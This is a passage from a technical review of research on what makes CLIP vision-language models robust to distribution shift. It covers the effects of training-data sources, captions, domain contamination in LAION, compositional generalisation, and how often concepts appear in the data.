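where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The fraction is the slope of the line, and a slope closer to 1 means more robustness. Training set size does not appear because it multiplies both sides by the same factor, which fits the finding that size moves models along a line but not off it.

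Suppose $\rho_1 = \rho_2$ and source A has cosines of 0.8 with the reference set and 0.4 with the shifted set, which gives a slope of 0.5. Source B has cosines of 0.6 with both sets, which gives a slope of 1. In an equal mixture, the training direction is the average of the two sources' directions, and if both sources are equally strong, the slope is (0.4 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.71. A mixture always has a slope between those of its sources.

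The averaged outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model fell on the same robustness line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. Developers can therefore estimate, without retraining on all the data, how a new source would change robustness.

These results support Fang and colleagues' view that the source of the training data matters, but they make it harder to explain CLIP's robustness by the diversity of that data. A mixture of Flickr and general web images is, in an obvious sense, more varied than either alone, yet a model trained on it is less robust to a given shift than one trained on the better of the two.

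### Captions that describe more than the class

The most direct challenge on the role of language is *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). They prove, for simplified linear models, that contrastive training with detailed captions can make a model less reliant on spurious features that mislead a classifier trained on labels. A spurious feature is a cue, such as a background, that appears with a class in the training data but does not define it.

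Suppose nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass. Grass is easier for a classifier trained on labels to learn than cows are, because it looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in colour, shape and pose. In contrastive training, the model must also match each cow photograph to its own caption rather than another cow's. If the captions describe the animals, the differences between cows help with this matching, so the model gives them more weight.

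In the mathematical version, the class $y$ is +1 or −1. A core feature $z_c$ (the cow) varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$. A spurious feature $z_s$ (the grass) is close to $y$ in nearly all training images but unrelated to it in the test images. After contrastive training, the model chooses the class by the sign of approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_c + z_s$$

Let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and take a test image of class +1 with a misleading background, so that $z_s = -1$. The contrastive model is right if $2z_c - 1$ is positive, which happens 69% of the time. With a helpful background it is right 93% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 81%. No model could exceed 85%. The label-trained classifier gets at most 67% overall and at most 33% on images with misleading backgrounds. If the captions name only the class, the $\sigma^2$ term disappears and the contrastive model's accuracy on images with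 misleading backgrounds falls to chance (50%).

Xue and colleagues also show that a caption can help with classes other than its image's own. A wolf photograph whose caption mentions a bare tree teaches the model that trees need not be green. In their second mathematical model, this can bring accuracy under shift to 100%, but only if enough classes share features. In their example with a spurious feature ten times as strong as the core one, guaranteeing this accuracy requires about 3,600 classes.

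The evidence from real images is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained on two captioned datasets and found that replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness. But they trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders, so the result is little evidence of how captions shape an image encoder. The contrastive models were also less accurate than the label-trained ones on ordinary images and about as accurate under shift, so their advantage was only in effective robustness.

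The theory contradicts the general claim that language cannot make a model more robust, but it conflicts less with the experiments of Fang and colleagues, who used whatever text people had posted on Flickr. One payphone photograph, for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and tags such as "phone", which barely describe how the payphone looks. The theory predicts little benefit from captions like these.

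*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that language had a small effect in a more varied setting. It compared CLIP models with label-trained classifiers on the same mixtures of visual styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. CLIP was consistently slightly more robust, possibly because of its richer captions. But the label-trained classifiers also became more robust as the number of styles grew, and they sometimes matched CLIP on a style absent from training. Language may therefore add to the robustness that comes from varied images.

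### Small training sets and other architectures

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, report that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images can match the robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. They built JANuS, a dataset of images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC that covers 100 of ImageNet's classes, and trained classifiers on its labels. The table gives accuracy on 100-class tasks. The CLIP figures are averages over ten different sets of 100 classes, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

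| ResNet-50 model | Training images | Ordinary images (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| Labels, JANuS | About 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| Labels, JANuS and more YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 85.2 | 71.8 |

The match is in average accuracy under shift. The classifier in the third row loses 22 points under shift and CLIP loses 13, so CLIP still appears to have more effective robustness. The classifier also learned only 100 classes, and its labels came from a large CLIP model, so it depended indirectly on OpenAI's 400 million pairs. (CLIP's labels were no better than human ones. On a smaller set of identical images they lowered accuracy under shift from 42% to 36%, so their main benefit was probably that they made more images usable.)

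The result therefore shows how little data a narrow task may need, but it doesn't explain what makes CLIP robust. On that question, the first two rows support Fang and colleagues. With the same architecture and kind of loss, and about the same number of images, changing the source of the images raised accuracy under shift by 15 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

Feuer and colleagues do disagree with them about architecture. They compared VGG-16, a network from 2014, with VOLO-D5, a much newer one, both trained only on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 25% to 55% on sketches and from 36% to 65% on ImageNet-R, which they say is more than the improvement on ordinary images would predict. If so, training data alone do not determine how a model's accuracy on shifted images relates to its accuracy on ordinary ones, which challenges the assumption behind effective robustness. But this does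 not explain CLIP's advantage, because OpenAI's models are robust with both ResNet and transformer encoders.

*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for architecture, concluding that it can matter more than the scale of the data. Shabtay and colleagues replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running memory of it, and trained all their models on the same 12 million pairs. On ImageNet-O, the two Mamba versions scored 49.8% and 48.1%. The best transformer trained on those pairs scored 40.1%, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times larger, scored 42.3%.

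That conclusion rests on ImageNet-O alone. Hendrycks and colleagues built this set from objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes to test whether models can detect unfamiliar objects, so it is unclear what classification accuracy on it measures. On the other four shifted sets, the Mamba model with the best ImageNet-O score averages 31.6% and the best transformer 31.5%. The Mamba model is also 2.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, so it shows no gain in effective robustness on those four sets. It also falls far short of making up for its smaller training dataset on them. For example, it scores 46.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 77.8% for OpenAI's CLIP model of similar size.

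The smaller gains may not even come from the image encoder. The Mamba models also had Mamba text encoders, while the transformers used LLaMA, a language model from Meta. When Shabtay and colleagues gave both kinds of image encoder the LLaMA text encoder, the Mamba version averaged 26.1% zero-shot accuracy over 28 datasets, compared with 27.3% for the best transformer.

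## Retraining CLIP without images that resemble the test sets

Fang and colleagues traced most of CLIP's robustness to the source of its training images but did not identify which of those images contribute to it. CLIP may recognise a sketched dog, for example, only because it has trained on sketched dogs.

Training data can contain near-copies of test images (sample contamination) or other images in the same style (domain contamination). OpenAI estimated only the effect of near-copies, and did so without retraining the model. A group in Tübingen later removed suspect images from LAION and retrained CLIP on the rest.

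### How closely LAION resembles the test sets

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared images by the cosine similarity of their vectors in an existing CLIP image encoder. A high value means two images are alike in both content and style. They trained on LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its duplicates and most repetitive images. CLIP performs almost as well when trained on this half-sized dataset (62.1% on ImageNet, against 62.9% with the full one), and the smaller size made it practical to retrain the model many times.

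For each test set, the table shows how many images have a closer match in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set, and how many have a near-copy in each training set.

| Test set | Images | Closer match in LAION (%) | Near-copy in LAION | Near-copy in ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 16.8 | 70 | 1,336 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 39.0 | 24 | 10 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 97.9 | 1,553 | 18 |
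| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 87.9 | 297 | 104 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 63.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 47.4 | 5 | 10 |

Nearly every image in ImageNet-Sketch has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet's training set, and 3.1% have a near-copy in LAION. On the reference test set, ImageNet models have the advantage instead, since 2.7% of the images have a near-copy in ImageNet's training set and only 0.14% have one in LAION.

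A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest LAION image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches helped, since an unusual sketch is likely both to be hard to recognise and to have few close matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images from the training data and retrained the model. Removing the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, while removing the 100 million least similar images lowered it almost not at all.

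Mayilvahanan and colleagues also checked whether the similar images were better training data for any purpose by testing the same models on two sets of digit images, which look nothing like ImageNet. Removing the images closest to ImageNet's test sets raised accuracy on the digits in several cases, so the benefit of those images seems specific to tests that resemble them.

### Removing every match closer than ImageNet's

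Removing 50 million images or more takes away much besides close matches. For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. For a test image $t_i$, let

$$s_i = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x)$$

be its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. The rule removes a LAION image $x$ if $s(t_i, x) > s_i$ for any test image $t_i$. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the data, with captions made from a template, so that the closest match to each test image was the same one that an ImageNet model trains on.

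Suppose the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a lion has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The rule removes a LAION sketch of a lion whose similarity to the test sketch is 0.75. It keeps a LAION photograph whose similarity is 0.55, unless the photograph is too close to some other test image. A sketch of a giraffe would probably stay, because giraffes are not an ImageNet class and no test sketch shows one.

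The rule removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, but fewer than 400,000 for each of the other test sets. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 | 23.3 |
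| Pruned for Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 22.7 |
| Pruned for R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 | 23.4 |
| Pruned for all six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 | 22.2 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that set from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, according to the line that Fang and colleagues fitted, so the pruned CLIP model kept about 31 points of an original 36-point lead. Pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set by only 3.4 points. Pruning for any of the other four sets changed accuracy on that set by less than half a point.

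Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy. They attribute the rest to more general features that CLIP learns from large and diverse data. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is harder to defend because the rule equalises only the closest match to each test image. About 8.9 million images in the pruned data still reached at least 90% of the permitted similarity to a test sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

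The similarity measure also comes from a CLIP model, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some close matches. A larger CLIP model ranked the test images by similarity to ImageNet in much the same way (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), but both models could miss the same matches.

The researchers did not try to remove all sketches, because that would have required a nearly perfect way to detect them, and they saw no clear way to define a sketch. For example, it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count.

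### Renditions that survived the pruning

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, settled on texture as the way to separate natural images from renditions. Images with fine, realistic texture count as natural, including photographs and some high-quality computer graphics. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Collages, images that consist mainly of text, and borderline cases such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand count as ambiguous.

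One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original in 93% of cases. The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and picked one for each category. The classifier for natural images was a large CLIP model fine-tuned to distinguish all three categories, while the one for renditions only separated renditions from everything else.

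Even a small share of missed renditions could spoil a set of photographs, so the researchers set each classifier's confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set were correctly classified. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set, so the method discards most of the data to keep the rest clean.

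The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M. The team released these sets as LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. Renditions therefore make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, and about 14% by the classifiers' default thresholds. For ImageNet's training set, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%.

The team also ran the classifiers on the pruned data from the 2023 experiment. Even after pruning for all six test sets, about 12 million images (6.4%) were clear renditions, three quarters of the original number. The model that scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch trained on at least as many, because the researchers had pruned its data only for that test set. Its training data no longer included the closest matches to the test sketches but still contained millions of other drawings, so the model's score is weak evidence of whether CLIP can generalise from photographs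 to sketches.

The test sets were mixed too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The team used the strict classifiers to clean the test sets, keeping about half of ImageNet-R and two thirds of ImageNet-Sketch. They did the same for DomainNet, which has images of 345 classes in six styles.

### CLIP trained only on photographs

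To measure domain contamination, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. They also made two mixed datasets by replacing some of LAION-Natural's images with renditions, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five test sets of natural images and seven test sets of renditions.

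| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

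On the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 17.81%, less than half the 39.58% scored by the model trained on the random sample. On the cleaned tests of natural images, it scored 2.7 points higher than that model. The loss on renditions looks smaller in the original tests, probably because some of their images are photographs.

The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, which LAION-Natural excludes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of renditions. The mixed datasets isolate it better because they contain only images that the classifiers assigned to one category with high confidence. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests to 40.78% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point.

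Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that this result directly challenges their 2023 paper, but the measurements in the two papers are compatible. Near-copies of the test sketches account for little of CLIP's accuracy on sketches, while other renditions account for much of it. The result undermines the earlier suggestion that large, diverse training data is enough for CLIP to learn features that carry over to new styles, because training on 57 million varied photographs worked much less well than training on a mixture of the same size. It also helps to explain why the lead of LAION models on sketches disappeared when Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on LAION's own images.

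Renditions do not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Some property of web photographs must be responsible for the robustness on these test sets. It could be another kind of domain contamination, since LAION may contain many casual snapshots like ObjectNet's. The classifiers would not detect this, because they put every photograph in one category.

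CLIP also kept some ability to recognise renditions. An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so CLIP does learn something from photographs that applies to drawings. The figure may be slightly too high, because if 2% of LAION-Natural is mislabelled, it contains over a million images that are not natural, though many of these would be ambiguous rather than clear renditions.

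Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects the images show. If LAION-Rendition contains more pictures of the test classes than LAION-Natural, some of the gain from adding renditions would come from their subjects. Accuracy on natural images stayed nearly constant, which suggests that this effect is small but does not test it directly.

Whether the result holds for the largest models is uncertain. These experiments used ViT-B/32, a small encoder by current standards, while SigLIP 2 was trained on more than a hundred times as many images. The best reason to expect a similar result at larger scale is that the gap stayed stable as the data grew. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images reached only about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample, at every dataset size tested from 4 to 57 million images.

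### Mixing photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the best mixture of natural images and renditions. They kept the dataset size fixed, varied the share of renditions, and plotted accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions. The best mixture was the one farthest from the plot's origin.

The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. Its text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, while the plot's caption gives 1:1 to 3:1. The plot marks 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1 as the best ratios, which matches the caption if renditions come first and the text if natural images do. An even split is the safest reading because it falls within both ranges. The team could not test an even split on datasets of more than about 32 million images because LAION-Rendition has only 16 million.

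In a second experiment, the researchers kept the natural images fixed and added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. However, adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of natural images. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the gains quickly diminished.

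These results may explain part of what Nguyen and colleagues found when they compared six web sources. If stock-photo sites and general web pages contain more drawings than Flickr does, models trained on their images should do better on renditions, and mixing Flickr photographs into that data should lower robustness to that shift.

### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

LAION-Natural tests CLIP on styles that are almost absent from its training data. The pruned LAION of 2023 posed an easier problem because it contained many sketches and many photographs of the test classes. The 2023 paper left open whether CLIP could combine the two, for example by recognising a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Researchers call this ability to recognise new combinations of familiar styles and classes compositional generalisation. Domain generalisation is the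 ability to handle a style that is entirely absent from training.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports a University of Freiburg team's test of both kinds of generalization. The team set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including lion, penguin, pizza and tractor. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on various combinations of classes and styles, then tested them on images of the 15 classes in one style, with all 345 classes as possible answers.

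All the training sets included photographs of every class, mostly from ImageNet-Captions. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (very simple doodles). The four main training sets differed in whether they included sketches of the 330 classes not used for testing, and whether they included the remaining styles. Another set added sketches of the 15 test classes, to show how well a model could do when trained on them directly. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

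| Training data | Sketches included | Other styles included | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | None | No | 19.5 |
| All styles except sketches | None | Yes | 30.1 |
| Photographs and some sketches | 330 other classes | No | 19.2 |
| All styles, some sketches | 330 other classes | Yes | 28.1 |
| All styles, all sketches (upper bound) | All 345 classes | Yes | 44.3 |

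Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by over 10 points, even though the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. The team kept the training sets at comparable sizes, so the gain came from variety rather than extra data. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches substantially, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly reduced it. The benefit seems to depend on how closely a style is related to sketches, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a more varied mixture of sources is not always better.

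CLIP still fell 14 points short of the upper bound with the best of the four main training sets. The team tried to close such gaps by gradually adding the missing images of the test classes. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added, and the models needed all of them to reach the upper bound.

The same experiments with two transformer encoders, with SigLIP's loss and with larger sets of photographs gave broadly similar results. The gain from variety was smaller on the largest set, CC12M, which has about 10 million image–text pairs from the web. CLIP scored 48.3% on sketches without added styles and 51.2% with them. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the many sketches and pieces of clip art already in CC12M. This domain contamination makes it difficult to run the experiment on web data without first filtering by style. The researchers suggest using LAION-Natural instead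 but lacked the computing power to do so.

### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

Surprisingly, training on sketches of 330 classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of another 15 in the main experiment, where accuracy was 28.1% with those sketches and 30.1% without them. The difference is only 2 points, with a spread between runs of up to 1.4, and it reversed slightly with one of the other encoders, with SigLIP's loss and with CC12M. When the other styles were absent, however, adding the sketches did not improve accuracy on the held-out classes in any of the team's variations. With CC12M, it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%.

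The Freiburg team suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in the training data shows one of the 330 classes, the model can learn to associate sketches with those classes. It may then match a sketch of a lion more closely to "tiger" than to "lion", because it has trained on sketches of tigers but not of lions.

To test this, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes not in DomainNet. The model still trained on sketches, but none of the sketched classes was a possible answer in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The new sketches came from a different collection and showed different subjects, which could account for some of the gain. In another experiment, they kept the new sketches and gradually removed the original ones. Accuracy mostly rose as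 the overlap with the possible answers shrank, which supports the shortcut explanation.

CLIP can therefore combine a familiar style with a familiar class fairly well under favourable conditions, reaching 36.9% out of a possible 44.3%. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot create these conditions because they don't know which classes its users will list.

The team suggests that the same ability explains why the pruned model from 2023 lost so little accuracy. Its training data lacked the sketches closest to the test images but still included sketches of many other things, as well as photographs of the test classes. This is plausible, but the pruning rule may not have removed every sketch of a test class. The model may also have trained on less similar sketches of the same objects, which would have made its task easier than the one in the Freiburg experiment.

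### Why CLIP failed on doodles

CLIP could barely combine styles and classes on quickdraw images, which are doodles. A model trained on all styles, but with doodles of only 330 classes, correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes and 1.7% of doodles from the 15 held-out classes. Random guessing would score 0.3%. CLIP can therefore recognise images as crude as doodles, but what it learned about them barely carried over to new classes.

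The researchers first suspected that their captions might be encouraging the model to keep doodles apart from other images. They had written the captions for DomainNet's images from templates, and about half named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat". When they used only neutral words such as "image" and "picture", the vectors of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell further, to 0.7%.

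For each class and style, they then identified the neurons in the image encoder that most influenced the model's answer, and the earlier neurons that most affected those. The resulting networks for doodles were less similar to those for other styles (0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the other styles' networks were to one another (0.268). The team infers that CLIP processes doodles somewhat separately from other styles. Separate processing would work for classes CLIP has seen as doodles, but would prevent it from applying what it learned about penguins from photographs and paintings to doodles of them. The evidence is a correlation that rests on one unusual style, so it doesn't establish that the separation causes the failure.

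### The same tests without captions

When the test style was absent from training, the Freiburg team's label-trained classifiers scored higher than CLIP on four of the five styles, including clip art (30.8% against 27.4%) and doodles (10.1% against 4.8%). CLIP scored higher only on sketches (30.1% against 27.4%).

CLIP overtook the classifier when the training data included the test style for the other 330 classes, scoring 28.1% to the classifier's 22.2% on sketches and 34.6% to 28.6% on paintings. The shortcut affects both kinds of model. Replacing the sketches with ones of classes outside the test raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%, a gain almost as large as CLIP's. But training on sketches of only some classes hurt the classifier more than CLIP. In these experiments, training with captions seems to have helped less with entirely new styles than with new combinations of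 familiar styles and classes.

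## How often a concept appears in the training data

The experiments with photographs and renditions changed the style of CLIP's training images, but accuracy may also depend on how many of those images show a particular object or scene. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often thousands of concepts occur in training datasets and compared the counts with models' accuracy on the same concepts. They found that accuracy rises linearly as the number of examples grows exponentially. They concluded that CLIP does not achieve "zero-shot" generalisation in the strict sense, though Radford and colleagues had not claimed that it did.

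### Counting concepts in captions and images

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For classification, the concepts are the class names, such as "goldfish" or "abbey". For retrieval and image generation, they are the nouns in the captions or prompts. The team looked for each concept in five training datasets: CC-3M and CC-12M (general web pages), YFCC-15M (Flickr), LAION-400M, and LAION-Aesthetics.

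To search the captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions by word. A caption matched a multi-word concept if it contained every word. To search the images, they used RAM++, a neural network that tags pictures from a list of descriptions, and kept only high-confidence tags. A concept's frequency is the number of image-caption pairs in which both searches found it. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

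Udandarao and colleagues also used the two searches to estimate how many captions fail to match their images. They called a pair misaligned if the image and the caption had no concept in common. By this measure, 36.5% of pairs were misaligned in YFCC-15M, about 17% in CC-3M and CC-12M, and 5.3% in LAION-400M. When they checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand, they got similar rates, including 40.5% for YFCC-15M and 7% for LAION-400M. YFCC-15M's Flickr captions often give only a photograph's context, while LAION-400M's low rate is probably due to its CLIP filter.

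### A constant gain for each tenfold increase

The team tested 10 CLIP models on 17 classification and two retrieval datasets, and 24 image generators on eight sets of prompts. For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of matching training pairs and $b$ is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in $f$. The table gives average classification accuracy, in per cent, for concepts grouped by frequency.

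| Model and training data | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-3M | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| ViT-B/16, YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Between the second and last columns, the ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M gains 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so $b$ is about 6.2. If the relation held for a single concept with 100 examples, gaining 6.2 points would take 900 more examples, and gaining another 6.2 would take 9,000 more. Doubling the number of examples would add 1.9 points. The actual steps are uneven (5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points), so a straight line is only an approximation, and the curve has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

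The pattern was similar with other prompts, with counts from captions or images alone, and with two modified versions of CLIP's training method. In CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these are ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad ones, such as "dog".

### Similar images, synthetic data and zero counts

A common concept is likely to have more training images that closely resemble the test images, and this similarity alone could explain the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues used Mayilvahanan and colleagues' pruning method to examine a model trained on LAION-200M without the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation set. The relation remained. This control is weaker for the other 16 classification datasets, because removing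 images that resemble ImageNet's may leave many that resemble a test set of aircraft or flowers.

Web datasets also tend to share the same common and rare concepts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the four used for CLIP. To see whether the result depends on this shared distribution, the team tested a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts. They found the same relation in that model.

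Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with no matches out of their main analysis because their search misses some examples, so a count of zero may be wrong. Including these concepts did not remove the trend. Models trained on the smaller datasets did worst on them, but the LAION-400M models classified them about as well as concepts with 1 to 10 matches, and the ViT-L/14 model reached 60.4%. Either the search missed many examples, or CLIP can recognise some concepts from related images and text. The second possibility would be a form of the generalisation that Udandarao and colleagues doubt, and their counts cannot rule it out.

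The controls also don't account for how difficult the concepts are. Rare concepts include many bird species and aircraft variants, which are hard to tell apart however many examples a model is trained on. Some common concepts are everyday objects from CIFAR-10, where a model has only ten classes to choose from. Part of the slope may therefore reflect harder tests for rarer concepts.

### Let It Wag!

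To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 web images of 290 concepts that are among the least frequent in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. The median concept matches fewer than 100 of LAION-400M's image-text pairs. The team searched for images posted after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet.

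| Model | Training data | ImageNet (%) | Let It Wag! (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CC-12M | 37.4 | 11.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's private data | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.0 | 39.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 70.2 | 44.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, filtered by DFN | 83.4 | 71.9 |

The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on Let It Wag! ranged from 12 to 37 points and was generally smaller for the best models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on Let It Wag!, so CLIP models can get better at recognizing rare concepts. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from rarity, because the test has many closely related species and aircraft, and the researchers did not compare CLIP with a model trained on plenty of examples of each.

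### CLIP and label-trained models on unbalanced data

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared CLIP with classifiers trained on labels and came to a more favourable conclusion. They counted how often each ImageNet class appears in captions, then calculated the rank correlation of that frequency with a model's accuracy on the class and with the number of test images the model assigned to it. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a model that assigns far more images to common classes is biased towards them.

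| Training data | Frequency and accuracy: labels | Frequency and accuracy: CLIP | Frequency and predictions: labels | Frequency and predictions: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

(LAIONet consists of about 3.3 million LAION-400M images whose captions match ImageNet classes.)

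Wen and colleagues trace much of the difference to the contrastive task. During training, an ordinary classifier compares each image with all the classes, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the same batch. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows a kuvasz, a breed of dog. For an ordinary classifier, "kuvasz" is the right answer for one of those images and a wrong answer for the other 9,999, so training mostly teaches the model not to choose it. In contrastive training with batches of 1,024, the kuvasz caption is used only in the batch that contains it, where it is right for one image and wrong for 1,023.

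To test this explanation, they trained ordinary classifiers with the possible answers at each step limited to a random subset of classes that always included the correct ones. The bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on template captions. Using around 100 of the 1,000 classes at each step worked best. Only the set of competing classes changed, so this is good evidence that the contrastive task itself reduces the bias.

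CLIP models trained on titles, descriptions and tags together were more accurate and less affected by concept frequency than models trained on only one of these. The correlation between frequency and accuracy also fell as the training set grew from about 100,000 to 3.3 million LAIONet images, and when the data included concepts outside ImageNet's classes. Wen and colleagues think these concepts share useful information with the rare classes.

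When Wen and colleagues cut some classes in ImageNet-Captions to a single image or none, CLIP trained from scratch failed on those classes. CLIP did much better when trained with a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned about them.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The two papers' main claims are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP does better on common concepts than on rare ones. Wen and colleagues found that this difference is larger for label-trained models. Wen and colleagues also report that rare classes have below-average accuracy even in CLIP models trained on LAION-2B.

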